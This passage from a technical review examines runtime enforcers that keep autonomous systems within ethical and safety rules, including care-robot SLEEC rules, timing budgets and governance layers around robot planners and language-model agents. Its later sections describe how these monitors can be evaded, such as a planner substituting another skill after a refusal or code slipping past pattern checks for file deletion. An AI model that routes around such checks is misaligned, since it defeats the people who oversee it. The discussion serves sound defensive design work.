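Bracketing the exceptions the other way, so that the last true exception wins, would help the injured patient but break other rules. In the session-start rule, a warm room matters only if the robot is about to close the door for privacy. With the other brackets, the robot would ask permission to keep the door open even when nobody wanted it closed. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with higher stakes. A firefighting drone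 sounds an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, it flies home instead, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees Celsius, in which case the rule requires nothing. With the other brackets, heat alone would cancel the alarm, so the drone would stay silent at a fire with nobody nearby.

The published template is right when each exception responds to the one before it, as in the drone rule, but wrong for a danger that can arise independently of the earlier conditions. Such a danger needs its own rule. The exercise rule could become two:

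- If the patient has physical issues from the exercises, announce that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.
- If the patient is not exercising and has no such issues, show the next exercise after one minute, unless they did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them, unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask for their input.

The first rule would also protect a patient who keeps exercising despite the pain. The published exercise rule doesn't apply to such a patient, and if the patient complained of being tired, the robot would encourage them under the tiredness rule.

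The rule for patients who aren't ready to eat has the same fault. Its clause about hypoglycaemia comes after the clauses about sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk only gets a reminder to eat. Eating is at least the right thing to do, but the patient may be too confused to follow the advice, and the rule doesn't alert anyone.

The session-start rule has a different problem. Under its last clause, as printed, the robot does nothing if it hasn't asked for permission. It therefore never asks, and the session doesn't start for a patient in the warm room who cares about privacy. The clause should probably apply when the robot has already asked, and the running model may implement it correctly. Still, the same wording appears in both the paper and the replication package, even though four experts had reviewed the rules. A truth table for each rule would make such errors much easier to find.

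### Conditions that are true to a degree

Every condition in these rules is either true or false, although "too warm" and "very distressed" are matters of degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) represent SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. They regard ethics as a domain of possibilities and expect fuzzy logic to help resolve dilemmas.

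A degree of distress could help a robot choose between a mild response, such as lowering its voice, and a strong one, such as calling someone. But many obligations, such as alerting the nurse, are all-or-nothing, so someone still has to choose a cut-off. Fuzzy logic by itself also wouldn't help the patient with the sore knee, whose problem comes from the order of the clauses.

### Three regions of the ethics state space

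The enforcer for safety rules needed a definition of the states it should keep the system in, and so does this one. De Sanctis and colleagues start from the ethics state space Σ, which contains only the ethically relevant features of the robot and its surroundings. An ethical criterion θ divides it into three regions:

- The ethics-respectful region, θ(Σ), contains the states in which the robot's behaviour satisfies the criterion. In practice, this means that no SLEEC rule is triggered, on the assumption that the ruleset is complete.
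- The ethics-critical region, θ_crit(Σ), contains the states in which the behaviour may be unacceptable but corrective actions can return the robot to the first region. In practice, at least one rule is triggered.
- The ethics-disregarding region, θ_dis(Σ), contains the states in which the behaviour is unacceptable and the robot can't return.

A system is ethics enforceable if, after any change of state, there are obligations that will bring it back to the ethics-respectful region.

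A state is ethics-critical when a rule requires the robot to do something, even if nothing has gone wrong, as with the meal-delivery rule earlier. For example, when a patient is ready to train, the state is ethics-critical because the session-start rule requires the robot to greet the patient.

Meeting some obligations also can't return the robot to the first region. If a patient complains of being tired but prefers silence, the tiredness rule requires the robot to do nothing. If the patient keeps complaining, the rule remains triggered, so by the definition the robot stays in the ethics-critical region even though it is complying. Likewise, a knee problem that requires the robot to alert a nurse may persist long after the robot has done so.

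A better definition would be based on obligations instead of triggers. A state would be ethics-respectful if the robot had met, or was meeting on time, every obligation that currently applied to it. An ordinary greeting would then count as good behaviour, and a robot that ignored a patient would leave the ethics-respectful region when it missed the deadline. This definition would require the model to record what the robot had done. It would also require a time limit for every obligation, and most of the nine rules don't have one.

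### Situations without a rule

According to De Sanctis and colleagues, a robot can end up in the ethics-disregarding region because it has no rules, its rules are incomplete, or it doesn't fulfil its obligations. The first two causes are hard for an enforcer to detect. If a patient falls in the afternoon, outside training and mealtimes, none of the nine rules is triggered, because none mentions falls. The enforcer therefore can't distinguish the fall from an uneventful afternoon.

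A robot with an empty ruleset would look even better, because it would never trigger a rule. Only the assumption that the ruleset is complete excludes this robot from the ethics-respectful region, and the enforcer does not check that assumption.

The method used to derive the rules gives little reason to assume that they are complete. Townsend and colleagues describe the work of spelling out principles as inherently incomplete, and they write that nobody can be sure of having found every exception. They would stop when further work no longer increases confidence in a rule. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes the norms on which such rules draw as non-exhaustive.

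De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their ruleset may have gaps, and they rely on the elicitation method and the expert interviews to reduce them. That is reasonable for a research prototype. But saying "the robot is in the ethics-respectful region" means only that it complies with these nine rules, and people outside the project could easily think it means more.

A care centre could look for gaps in the rules once the robot was in use. Whenever a nurse had to step in but no rule had been triggered, staff could record what happened and tell the people who write the rules. This would reveal the gap around falls, but only after someone had fallen.

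### The 750 test cases

To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions in the nine rules, and listed the obligations that should follow in each case under Troquard and colleagues' semantics. A test program on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, sent the simulated conditions to the enforcer and logged the tasks it returned. The results matched the expected ones in all 750 cases.

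This is good evidence that the software computes the rules as specified. The 750 cases also seem enough for a ruleset of this size. The exercise rule's last clause is one of the hardest to reach, since it requires the right time of day and four true conditions. If the time was right in a quarter of the cases and each condition was true in half, about 12 cases (750 × 1/4 × 1/16) would have reached it.

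De Sanctis and colleagues go further and conclude that the approach effectively enforces ethical principles and always returns the system to the ethics-respectful region. The test can't support this conclusion because the expected answers came from the same rules and the same reading of "unless" as the answers being tested. Giving an injured patient the next exercise would therefore count as a success. Under the same assumption about random values, three in four of the simulated patients who had stopped exercising and had physical issues would have received the next exercise or some encouragement, and every case would have passed.

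The program also simulated the robot's perception and actions, so the test didn't require a camera to recognise that a patient had stopped exercising or a robot to find the nurse. It therefore couldn't show whether computing an obligation would change anything for a patient.

### The demonstration on ARI

De Sanctis and colleagues also connected the enforcer to ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics, and tried it with the exercise rule. ARI displayed the exercises on its screen and, when the second hedge clause applied, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. Pictures from GSSI Robotics also show it suspending the session. The demonstration shows that an outside enforcer can make a real robot switch between these responses, which the simulated test couldn't establish. The researchers present it as a proof of concept and don't report how many times they ran it or how often ARI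 recognised the user's condition correctly.

The prototype still lacks time constraints, including the minute's rest that this rule requires before the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues plan to add waiting and timeouts using functions that the robot's software platform already provides.

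## Which requirements an outside enforcer can guarantee, and how fast it must act

An enforcer can compute every obligation correctly and still fail to keep the system within its rules. Some rules are impossible to enforce by watching and correcting a system, and others require corrections sooner than the enforcer can make them. Researchers have studied mathematically which rules are enforceable since about 2000. Whether corrections arrive in time depends on engineering, and published measurements cover only part of that problem.

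### Halting a program or editing its actions

The theory treats a system's behaviour as a sequence of events, and a rule as the set of sequences it permits. Take a hospital robot that can scan a patient's wristband, give the patient a medicine and log the handover. One rule is that every handover needs its own scan first. Suppose the robot attempts this sequence, in which the second handover has no scan:

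scan, give, give, scan, give

*Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement*, by Shankar, Rollet and colleagues, traces runtime enforcement to Fred Schneider's monitors of 2000, which run alongside a program and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later proposed edit automata, which can also suppress an event, insert one, or hold events in memory until it is safe to release them.

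| What the enforcer does | What the robot ends up doing |
|---|---|
| Halts the robot | scan, give |
| Suppresses the second handover | scan, give, scan, give |
| Inserts a scan before it | scan, give, scan, give, scan, give |

All three enforcers are sound, because every resulting sequence satisfies the rule, and transparent, because none would have changed a correct sequence. But soundness and transparency don't determine which correction is best for the patient. If the second handover was a different medicine, suppressing it leaves the patient without a drug they need. If a fault made the robot repeat the first handover, inserting a scan leads to a double dose.

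Some systems rule out most of these options. Pinisetty and colleagues consider control programs that run forever, reading inputs and producing outputs in fixed steps. Their enforcer can't halt the program or delay an event, and must release exactly one event for each one it receives. It can only replace a bad event with a permitted one, such as "wait" instead of the second "give".

Pinisetty and colleagues' version of transparency also requires the enforcer to leave each event alone if it is acceptable after what the enforcer has already released, even if the robot has made a mistake earlier. Under a weaker version that protected only error-free sequences, an enforcer could replace every handover after the robot's first mistake with "wait" and still count as transparent.

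### Safety rules and liveness rules

A halting monitor can only cut a sequence short, so it suits safety rules, which state that something bad never happens. Formally, Π is a safety rule if every beginning of a permitted sequence is also permitted:

If Π(σ) holds, then Π(σ′) holds for every prefix σ′ of σ.

The scan rule meets this condition. The robot may do "scan, give, scan, give", and it would also comply if it stopped after any of those four actions.

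A liveness rule requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot eventually logs every handover. After "scan, give", the robot has not logged the handover, but it could still do so after any number of further actions. The enforcer can therefore never establish that the robot has broken the rule, and halting the robot would only ensure that the log is never written.

An edit automaton can sometimes help by holding "give" in memory until "log" arrives and then releasing both. This works for messages in a network, where the sender carries on regardless. Shankar and colleagues assume that delaying one event doesn't affect the events that follow. That assumption fails for the robot, which logs a handover only after completing it. If the enforcer holds back the handover, the log never arrives and the patient never gets the medicine.

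The practical remedy is to add a deadline. "Log every handover within ten minutes" is a safety rule because any violation happens at a definite moment. The care robot's rule about waking a patient within five minutes has the same form. To enforce the logging rule, an enforcer needs an effector that makes the robot write the log, and must use it before the ten minutes are up, because blocking the robot's actions can't meet a deadline.

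### How many steps a system may stray

Some rules allow a limited deviation, which places them between rules that a system breaks at once and rules that it can always still satisfy. *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems* (Charafeddine, El-Harake and colleagues, 2014) measures that limit with a number, *k*. The paper first gives every sequence one of four values. The table applies these values to the rule that the robot's next action after a handover must be to log it.

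| Sequence so far | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| scan | Currently true | The robot complies, but a later action could break the rule |
| scan, give | Currently false | The log is missing, but it could come next |
| scan, give, log | Currently true | The robot complies again |
| scan, give, scan | False | No later action can repair the omission |

The remaining value, "true", applies when no later action could break the rule.

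A rule is *k*-step enforceable if the longest unbroken stretch of "currently false" is shorter than *k* events. Here the stretch is one event long, so the rule is 2-step enforceable. *k* is also the most steps the enforcer may have to undo. If the robot scans another patient instead of writing the log, the enforcer has to reverse both that scan and the unlogged handover. If the rule allowed five other actions before the log, the stretch would be six events long and *k* would be 7. If the rule only required the robot to log the handover eventually, the stretch would have no maximum length, so no *k* would be large enough.

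A safety rule is never "currently false", because no later event can make up for a violation. Charafeddine and colleagues use this to prove that all safety rules are 1-step enforceable. The enforcer cancels the offending event and restores the state before it. Their tool, RE-BIP, does this for software built from components. It splits each relevant step so that the component performs the step, reports the new values to the monitor, and then either continues or restores its saved values. They used RE-BIP to prevent deadlock among the "dining philosophers", a standard test in which programs compete for shared resources, and to keep robots correctly placed on a map. *Fully-automated Runtime Enforcement of Component-based Systems with Formal and Sound Recovery* presents a later version of this work.

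The proof assumes that the enforcer can cancel any event. RE-BIP makes this possible by rewriting the components, along with any others that take part in the same step. An enforcer outside the system has only the effectors that the system offers, so the proof does not show that it can guarantee every safety rule.

An enforcer can't cancel some events. The ten-minute rule is broken when the clock reaches the tenth minute, which no enforcer can stop. The 2-step rule might require the enforcer to undo a handover after the patient has swallowed the pill. With physical systems, the enforcer usually has to prevent the bad event, so it needs to recognise the danger early enough to act.

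### What limited memory takes away

An edit automaton that holds events back may need unlimited memory, which no real enforcer has. Shankar and colleagues review several studies of what enforcers lose when their memory is limited. Fong studied monitors that record which events have occurred but not their order. Such a monitor can't apply the scan rule because "scan, give" and "scan, give, scan" leave the same record, although the robot may make another handover only after the second. Beauquier and colleagues showed more generally that edit automata with a finite number of states are strictly less powerful than unrestricted ones.

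Shankar and colleagues' own enforcer stores events in a buffer of fixed size. When the buffer is full, the enforcer drops events that don't affect whether the sequence will satisfy the rule. In one example, it receives 11 events. With unlimited memory, it releases ten and suppresses one that would have made the rule impossible to satisfy. With room for seven events, it releases nine. Both outputs comply with the rule.

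The enforcer can always find events to drop if its buffer has at least as many places as the rule has states. A sequence that fills the buffer must return the rule to an earlier state, so the enforcer can drop the events in between. For example, a car's enforcer that is waiting for evidence that the driver has a hand on the wheel, a foot on the brake and eyes on the road doesn't need to store "hand on the wheel" five times.

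An event that makes no difference to the rule may still be important for another reason. In another of Shankar and colleagues' examples, a car sends its steering commands to a remote log whenever it stops. If the rule only distinguishes stopping from moving, the enforcer may drop a "move left" command when its buffer fills. Dropping it would comply with the rule, but an engineer investigating a crash might need that command. The enforcer does at least switch permanently to a "degraded" status after dropping an event.

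### A correction must exist and be within reach

The theory implies that a MAPE-K enforcer can guarantee a requirement only if some correction would keep the system compliant or make it compliant again, the enforcer has an effector that can carry out that correction, and the correction takes effect in time.

Sometimes no correction exists. Pinisetty and colleagues' enforcer picks a replacement from the events that would keep the program within its rule, and if there are none, the replacement is undefined. They therefore identify which safety rules their enforcer can handle. In other cases a correction exists, but the enforcer can't make it. For example, a nurse could correct a wrong pressure on the ventilator, but RSE's enforcer can't.

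RSE represents these limits with the enforceability condition ρ, and its rules do nothing when ρ is false. This can make the outcome worse than it has to be. The delivery robot from earlier moves at 1 metre per second and needs half a metre to stop. If someone opens a door and the robot detects a descending staircase 0.4 metres ahead, it can't stop in time, and it can't return to safety after a fall, so ρ is false. The enforcer sends no command, and the robot goes over the edge at full speed.

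If it braked anyway, it would reach the edge at about 0.45 metres per second, with a fifth of the energy. It could also sound an alarm for anyone on the stairs. The designer has to add this response as a separate branch:

If ¬α(*ep*), then if ρ(*ep*), carry out the enforcement plan; otherwise, carry out the fallback.

When the rule can no longer be kept, the fallback should limit the harm without relying on whatever made ρ false. If the brakes have failed, for example, another brake command is useless, but cutting power to the motors or calling for help may still work.

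RSE has fail-safe configurations, such as locking the pill dispenser, but a false ρ doesn't trigger them. Bonfanti and colleagues left it to future work to establish when a safety assertion can be enforced during operation. Until there is a general method, designers have to work out ρ for each system, as the calculation for a moving robot illustrates.

### The time available

A system reaches an irrecoverable state when no available correction can prevent the harm any longer. The enforcer therefore has to meet this condition:

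time to detect + time to decide + time to start acting < time until the state is irrecoverable

Detection time includes the wait for the next reading, and action time includes any wait for a quiescent state, in which the robot can safely change what it is doing.

The delivery robot must stay half a metre from the stairs and needs another half metre to brake, so at full speed its state is irrecoverable, as far as this rule is concerned, once it is 1 metre away. The earlier calculation of its safety margin included the time between readings and the time in transit, but assumed that the enforcer decides instantly and the robot brakes at once. Without those assumptions, the safe region has to end at this distance from the stairs:

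*b* = *r* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *v*(*T* + *τ* + *D* + *W*) + ε

As before, *r* is the distance in the rule, *v* the speed, *T* the time between readings, *τ* the transit time and ε the sensor error. The new terms are *a*, the deceleration when braking, *D*, the time the enforcer takes to decide, and *W*, the time before the robot's brakes take hold. The example assumes these values:

- *r* = 0.5 metres and ε = 0.1 metres
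- *a* = 1 metre per second squared, which gives the half-metre braking distance
- *T* = 0.5 seconds, *τ* = 0.1, *D* = 0.1 and *W* = 0.2, for a total delay of 0.9 seconds

| Speed | Distance covered during the delay | Braking distance | Where the safe region ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.125 m | 1.175 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.9 m | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.8 m | 2 m | 4.4 m |

At 1 metre per second, the enforcer has 0.9 seconds in the worst case, and the assumed delays use all of it. If the enforcer took 0.3 seconds to decide instead of 0.1, the robot would stop 0.3 metres from the stairs and break the rule.

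The robot's speed also affects whether a faster enforcer would help. Suppose its sensor can detect the stairs only from 3 metres away. At 2 metres per second, the robot has 0.2 seconds between detecting them and reaching an irrecoverable state. The next sensor reading may take longer than that to arrive, so in the worst case the robot would break the rule even if the enforcer decided instantly.

With this sensor, the robot's highest safe speed is about 1.47 metres per second. An enforcer that took no time to decide would raise it only to 1.53, while halving the time between readings would raise it to 1.64. Reading the sensor more often, or driving more slowly, would therefore help this robot more than speeding up the rule engine.

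### What the researchers measured

Both research teams timed their enforcers, but they timed different things.

| | RSE | SLEEC@run.time |
|---|---|---|
| What the time covers | One cycle of the managed software and the enforcer | From a simulated change in conditions until the robot receives an obligation |
| Hardware | Intel Core i7-10700F processor, 64 GB of memory | Workstation with an Intel Xeon W5, connected by WiFi to a TurtleBot 4 with a Raspberry Pi 4B |
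| Sample | 20 cycles in five scenarios | 750 test cases |
| Result | 44 to 202 ms | 63 to 104 ms, average 76.1 ms |

In RSE, the enforcer took most of the running time in every cycle, and about 90 percent when it had to correct something. Bonfanti and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulator that runs the rule model, which its developers built for checking designs rather than for speed. Their figures don't fully support that explanation. In the slowest cycle, the enforcer took 187 of the 202 milliseconds, but running the model took only 51. Unless the simulator also accounts for some of the time recorded elsewhere, the cycle would still last about 150 milliseconds even if the simulator took no time.

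These times are acceptable for a pill dispenser. Bonfanti and colleagues want to make the ventilator's enforcer faster, but the delay is already small for apnoea. The ventilator waits at least 10 seconds before treating a pause in breathing as apnoea, so 0.2 seconds adds at most 2 percent. The same delay would be much more serious for a rule about pressure within a single breath, because a breath may last only a second or two.

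SLEEC@run.time has a similar distribution of delays. The server that runs the rules took an average of 1.68 milliseconds. De Sanctis and colleagues attribute much of the remaining time to updating the enforcer's knowledge and passing requests between separate programs. WiFi contributed little, with an average round trip of 3.4 milliseconds. To make the enforcer faster, an engineer could probably save more time by combining the programs than by simplifying the rules.

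The 76.1-millisecond measurement starts after a test program has supplied the condition and ends when the robot receives the obligation. It excludes the time a camera needs to recognise that a patient has stopped exercising, the wait for a quiescent state and the robot's own movement. A robot driving at 1 metre per second would need 20 seconds to reach a nurse 20 metres away. De Sanctis and colleagues are right to call the enforcer's overhead negligible in this setting, but the figure doesn't measure how fast the robot responds to the patient.

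They also ran 250 cases on a 2020 laptop and reported an average of 0.113 milliseconds. That is less than the rule server alone took on the workstation, so they probably meant 0.113 seconds.

### What happens as the rules multiply

The care robot has only nine rules, with 23 clauses (default responses and exceptions) in total. To test how the enforcer performs with larger rule sets, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule models with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule. They ran 50 test cases on each model, or 5,500 in total.

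The rule server's time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses:

time ∝ (number of clauses)^2.07

Doubling the number of clauses therefore roughly quadruples the server's time. The other parts of the enforcer slowed down much less. The server was still faster than the other parts with up to about 100 clauses, but became the main source of delay in larger models. It took less than 300 milliseconds in about half of the combinations tested, including some with around 300 clauses.

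Real rule sets are much smaller. The largest one that De Sanctis and colleagues took from the literature for comparison is for an autonomous car and has 39 rules and about 58 clauses. The server needed about 15 milliseconds for an artificial model of similar size. They conclude that growth is unlikely to be a problem in practice, which seems right for a single robot with a fixed job. A hospital that added a rule after every incident, for several kinds of robot task, could eventually have so many rules that each addition noticeably slowed the server. It could reduce the delay by loading only the rules for the current task.

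### Why an average doesn't settle a deadline

A hard deadline, which the enforcer must never miss, requires an upper limit on the delay, because a robot that usually brakes in time can still fall down the stairs. Neither team established such a limit.

Average cycle times can also hide how slow the enforcer is when it intervenes, which is when speed matters most. In the ventilator scenario in which the patient starts three breaths in a row, the five published cycles averaged 108 milliseconds, but the slowest, which was the only one that required a correction, took 202 milliseconds.

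The longest time in a test isn't an upper limit either. None of SLEEC@run.time's 750 cases took longer than 110 milliseconds. If the cases were independent and typical of real use, a standard statistical estimate (3 divided by the number of trials) gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.4 percent of all cases would exceed that time. But an enforcer that evaluates its rules twice a second makes 7,200 decisions an hour, so even 0.4 percent would mean almost 30 late decisions an hour. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one decision in a million would be late would take about three million trials with no late decisions.

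In the detailed results, the component that analyses and plans once took 297 milliseconds, although the longest time for the whole enforcer was 104 milliseconds. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that such delays occurred in cases that produced no obligation, so the robot wasn't waiting for anything and the total doesn't include them. That was true in the test, but nothing suggests that a slow case can never produce an obligation. Most of the slow cases came soon after the rule server started, so the robot might have to wait for one if a patient's glucose fell just after a restart. Running some practice cases before connecting the enforcer to the robot would reduce this risk.

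Guaranteeing a maximum response time would require control over everything that can delay the enforcer, including the operating system, the network and other programs on the same computer. Bonfanti and colleagues acknowledge that very time-critical systems need a different method, designed for timing rules.

### When the enforcer runs out of time

RSE partly addresses slow decisions with a timeout. If the rule model runs too long, the round ends with no enforcement applied, and the system continues unprotected when it may be in danger.

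The delivery robot's safe region ends 2 metres from the stairs, which allows for one round of readings. If that round times out, the robot travels another half metre during the half-second wait for the next one and, in the worst case, stops at the top step. To tolerate one missed round, the safe region would have to end 2.5 metres from the stairs.

A second attempt may also fail. If another program was briefly using the processor, the next round will probably finish on time. But if the current readings make the model run too long, similar readings will too, and the robot will continue towards the stairs without a correction.

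An alternative is to stop the robot whenever a decision is late. This protects it from the stairs, but also stops it when there is no danger. If one round in 1,000 timed out, a robot running two rounds a second would stop about every eight minutes. It could instead slow down after the first timeout and stop only after the second, if the margin allows for both.

Stopping isn't safe for every system, so the right response to a timeout depends on what the system does.

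| System | If it continues | If it stops | A reasonable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | It may reach the stairs | The parcel is late | Slow down, then stop |
| Pill dispenser | It may release a pill too soon after another | The patient may miss a dose | Keep the compartment locked for a short time, then call the carer |
| Ventilator | It may leave apnoea uncorrected | The patient may get no air | Keep ventilating and sound an alarm |
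| Care robot carrying hot soup | It may ignore an urgent obligation | It may block a corridor with the soup in its hands | Put the soup down, then call a nurse |

A timeout with a safe fallback puts an upper limit on how long a decision can take, which faster average times can't do. Suppose the delivery robot brakes whenever it has waited 0.1 seconds for the enforcer's decision. It then starts braking within the time that the margin allows, however slow the rule model is. The designer can choose the timeout by weighing unnecessary stops against space, since each extra 0.1 seconds makes those stops less likely but uses another 10 centimetres of corridor.

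The robot has to run this timer, because a crashed enforcer can't send a brake command. RSE's timeout, by contrast, limits only the enforcer's computing time, so the danger can last longer than the timeout.

The ventilator can't get the same guarantee, because it can't safely stop. Switching to controlled mode after a timeout would at least give the patient air, but the switch might fail if the ventilator's controller is faulty, which is one of the situations the enforcer is meant to handle. The last fallback is a nurse, so the alarm has to sound early enough for the nurse to reach the bed.

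## Loops that contain AI models, as the governed system or as the manager

In a MAPE-K loop, an AI model can be part of the managed system or part of the manager. In the first case, a language model (an AI program trained on large amounts of text) might plan a care robot's day while an enforcer with fixed rules watches what the robot does. In the second, a language model might read the robot's logs and decide whether to call a nurse. Engineers can check a fixed enforcer before use, however erratic the planner is, but they lose much of that ability if a model makes the enforcer's decisions.

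### A governance layer around a robot's planner

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) places a "Runtime Governance Layer" between an AI agent that plans a robot's tasks and the software that moves the robot. The agent can't command the motors and can only request a capability package, a ready-made skill such as grasping an object. Each package's manifest lists the skill's preconditions, the permissions it needs, its risk level, how to undo it and where it may run.

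| Component | Role in the loop | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Execution watcher | Monitor | Follows force, speed, position, timing and retries while a skill runs |
| Policy guard | Analyse | Compares a requested skill and its parameters with the rules |
| Recovery manager | Plan | Chooses a retry, a return to an earlier safe state, a lower-risk mode, a stop or a handover to a person |
| Policy knowledge | Knowledge | Holds the rules, the limits, the recovery strategies and a profile of the robot's surroundings |

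Each rule in the policy guard sets a condition on the request and its context. If the condition is met, the guard allows the request, modifies it, denies it or escalates it to a person, as the rule specifies. Before the request reaches the guard, an admission step checks that the skill exists and that the agent has permission to use it.

Suppose the agent's task is to fetch an object from a room where people work. The guard allows the robot to drive there but reduces the force and speed of its grasp. When the watcher detects a person close to the robot, the layer pauses the grasp and resumes it after the person leaves. In a simulation with no people, another profile could let the same grasp run at full speed without any change to the agent.

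The guard acts before a skill starts, so in Bonfanti and colleagues' RSE framework it sanitises the agent's outputs. The watcher and the recovery manager do grey-box enforcement.

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both the admission step and the guard. The proof assumes that the robot's software accepts commands from nowhere else. It does not show that the checks give the right answer, and in the experiment 17 of 507 unauthorised requests passed them.

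### What the robot simulation measured

The experiment used a simulated robot arm on a mobile base, with six skills and four profiles. Each method had 1,000 trials. In half, the request was unauthorised, for example because it involved a forbidden zone. In the other half, something went wrong while the skill ran, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The middle column of the table covers the team's imitations of two earlier robot safety systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which only check plans in advance.

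| Result | No governance | Checks in advance only | Full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised requests intercepted | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected while a skill ran | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Violations after which the robot carried on unsafely | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries from failures | 33.4% | 32.0% to 38.3% | 90.7% |

Much of this follows from how the team built the comparison. Both imitations used the same advance checks as the full layer, so they intercepted the same share of requests. Neither had a watcher, so they couldn't detect anything after those checks. The table confirms that advance checks can't respond to a person who walks in halfway through a grasp, but that was clear without a simulation.

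The 61.3 percent is also close to a value the researchers set. Their simulated watcher detects each violation with a preset probability, called its sensitivity, rather than by analysing sensor data. The sensitivity ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 across the profiles and averages 0.6. Qin and colleagues attribute the small excess over 60 percent to repeated chances of detecting the same violation. But when they set the sensitivity to 0.6 in every profile, the watcher detected only 46.9 percent of violations.

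The rate of unsafe continuation needs even more caution. The watcher missed 38.7 percent of violations, yet the paper counts only 22.2 percent as unsafe continuation and doesn't explain the gap. Detected violations and unsafe continuations together make up 79.6 percent of the total at every tested sensitivity up to 0.6, and 96.4 percent from 0.8 upwards. The watcher responds to people near the robot only at sensitivities above 0.7, and these incidents made up a sixth of the violations, which is about the size of the increase. So the 22.2 percent probably leaves out most of the cases in which a person came too close and the watcher didn't respond. The full layer detected only 24.8 percent of all incidents with people near the robot, its worst result for any type of violation.

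These trials used no AI model. The program drew the requests at random, so the trials couldn't show how a planner behaves after a refusal. A capable planner might look for another skill with the same effect, and a rule that names only the first skill wouldn't stop it.

The design also needs an agent that acts by requesting separate skills. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that some robots instead use a single learned model that turns camera images directly into movement. Such a robot makes no requests for a guard to check, so an enforcer could only limit the movements themselves, for instance by capping the arm's speed.

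### AgentSpec's rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, such as an email account or a payment service. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing rules that such an agent must follow. Each rule names a trigger, one or more checks and one or more enforcement actions. Their example for an agent with access to a bank account reads, in plain words:

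- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforce: ask the user to approve the transfer.

A rule is a triple *r* = (η, *P*, *E*), where η is the triggering event, *P* is a set of true-or-false checks and *E* is a sequence of enforcement actions. The rule applies if η occurs and every check in *P* is true. Besides asking the user, AgentSpec can stop the agent, run an action the rule's author chose in advance, or tell the model about the violation and have it propose something else.

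That last option helps with a problem from the delivery robot's corridor, where a planner that isn't given the reason it was stopped keeps choosing the same route. A model that receives the reason can change its plan. The new plan may break another rule, so the enforcer should check it before the agent carries it out. AgentSpec's formal definition doesn't require this check.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs computer programs. Given 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 types of risk, it attempted to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, as a user would, and let 58 run because they were harmless.

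The paper's claim of detecting over 90 percent of risky programs seems to leave out two types of risk for which the rules flagged nothing. For those types, the agent's programs didn't contain the bug it had been instructed to include. Without them, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent. Most of the misses were programs with side channels, which leak information indirectly, for instance through how long a calculation takes. The rules flagged 3 of those 25 programs.

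The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79 percent of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as dropping or breaking things. With rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent, a fairly small drop. The third, a self-driving system, complied with traffic law in all eight test scenarios under rules that the team adopted from an earlier project.

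These are better tests of enforcement than the robot simulation, because real models chose the first two agents' actions. But the team wrote the programming agent's rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, and experts examined every flagged program. An office worker asked to approve the same program may do so without reading the code.

The checks add little delay. They took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average to evaluate, while the programming agent took about 25 seconds per task and the household agent about 10.

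### When the condition is about language

Tool calls are easy to intercept because the agent's software makes them all through one function. AgentSpec hooks into that function in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents. A call to make a bank transfer includes a recipient and an amount, so an exact rule can check the recipient against a list and the amount against a limit.

A tool that runs programs is harder to govern, because its single argument can be any program. AgentSpec's check for destructive commands searches for commands such as "rm", which deletes files on many computers, but a program can delete a file in other ways. Another check compares the web addresses in a program with an approved list. Wang and colleagues concede that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate.

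Free text has no fields for an enforcer to compare. AgentSpec mentions a check called "contains_sensitive_info" for an assistant that sends emails, but doesn't test it in any of its three experiments. A pattern search can find a password that follows the word "password", but not one given as "it's the dog's name and the year we got married". To detect that, the enforcer needs a classifier, a model that judges what a text means and sometimes misjudges it.

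Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a hospital's assistant sends 10,000 messages a month and 20 of them disclose private data. If the classifier detects 95 percent of disclosures and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless messages, it flags 19 of the 20 disclosures and about 200 harmless messages. Only roughly one flag in eleven would be a real disclosure, so the staff who review the flags may well stop reading carefully.

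Whether a message is a disclosure also depends on who receives it. The care robot's rules require it to send the alert "Mrs Rossi's glucose was low again" to her nurse, but sending the same message to her neighbour would breach her privacy. The classifier therefore cannot settle the question just by recognising medical information, even if it does so perfectly.

Designers can send fewer messages to the classifier by first using rules to check whatever can be determined exactly. The recipient's address is part of the tool call, so a rule can allow the robot's messages about Mrs Rossi to her nurse and pass only the others to the classifier. A robot that speaks aloud is harder to govern because anyone in the room can hear it. The enforcer would also have to hold back each sentence until the classifier had finished, since the robot can't take back what it has said.

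### When no single action is harmful

One of the household robot's test tasks is to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The steps before the pour are harmless, and most of them are also part of watering a plant. AgentSpec prevents the damage by checking, before any pour, whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet. This works because the harm comes from one recognisable action, which the enforcer can block.

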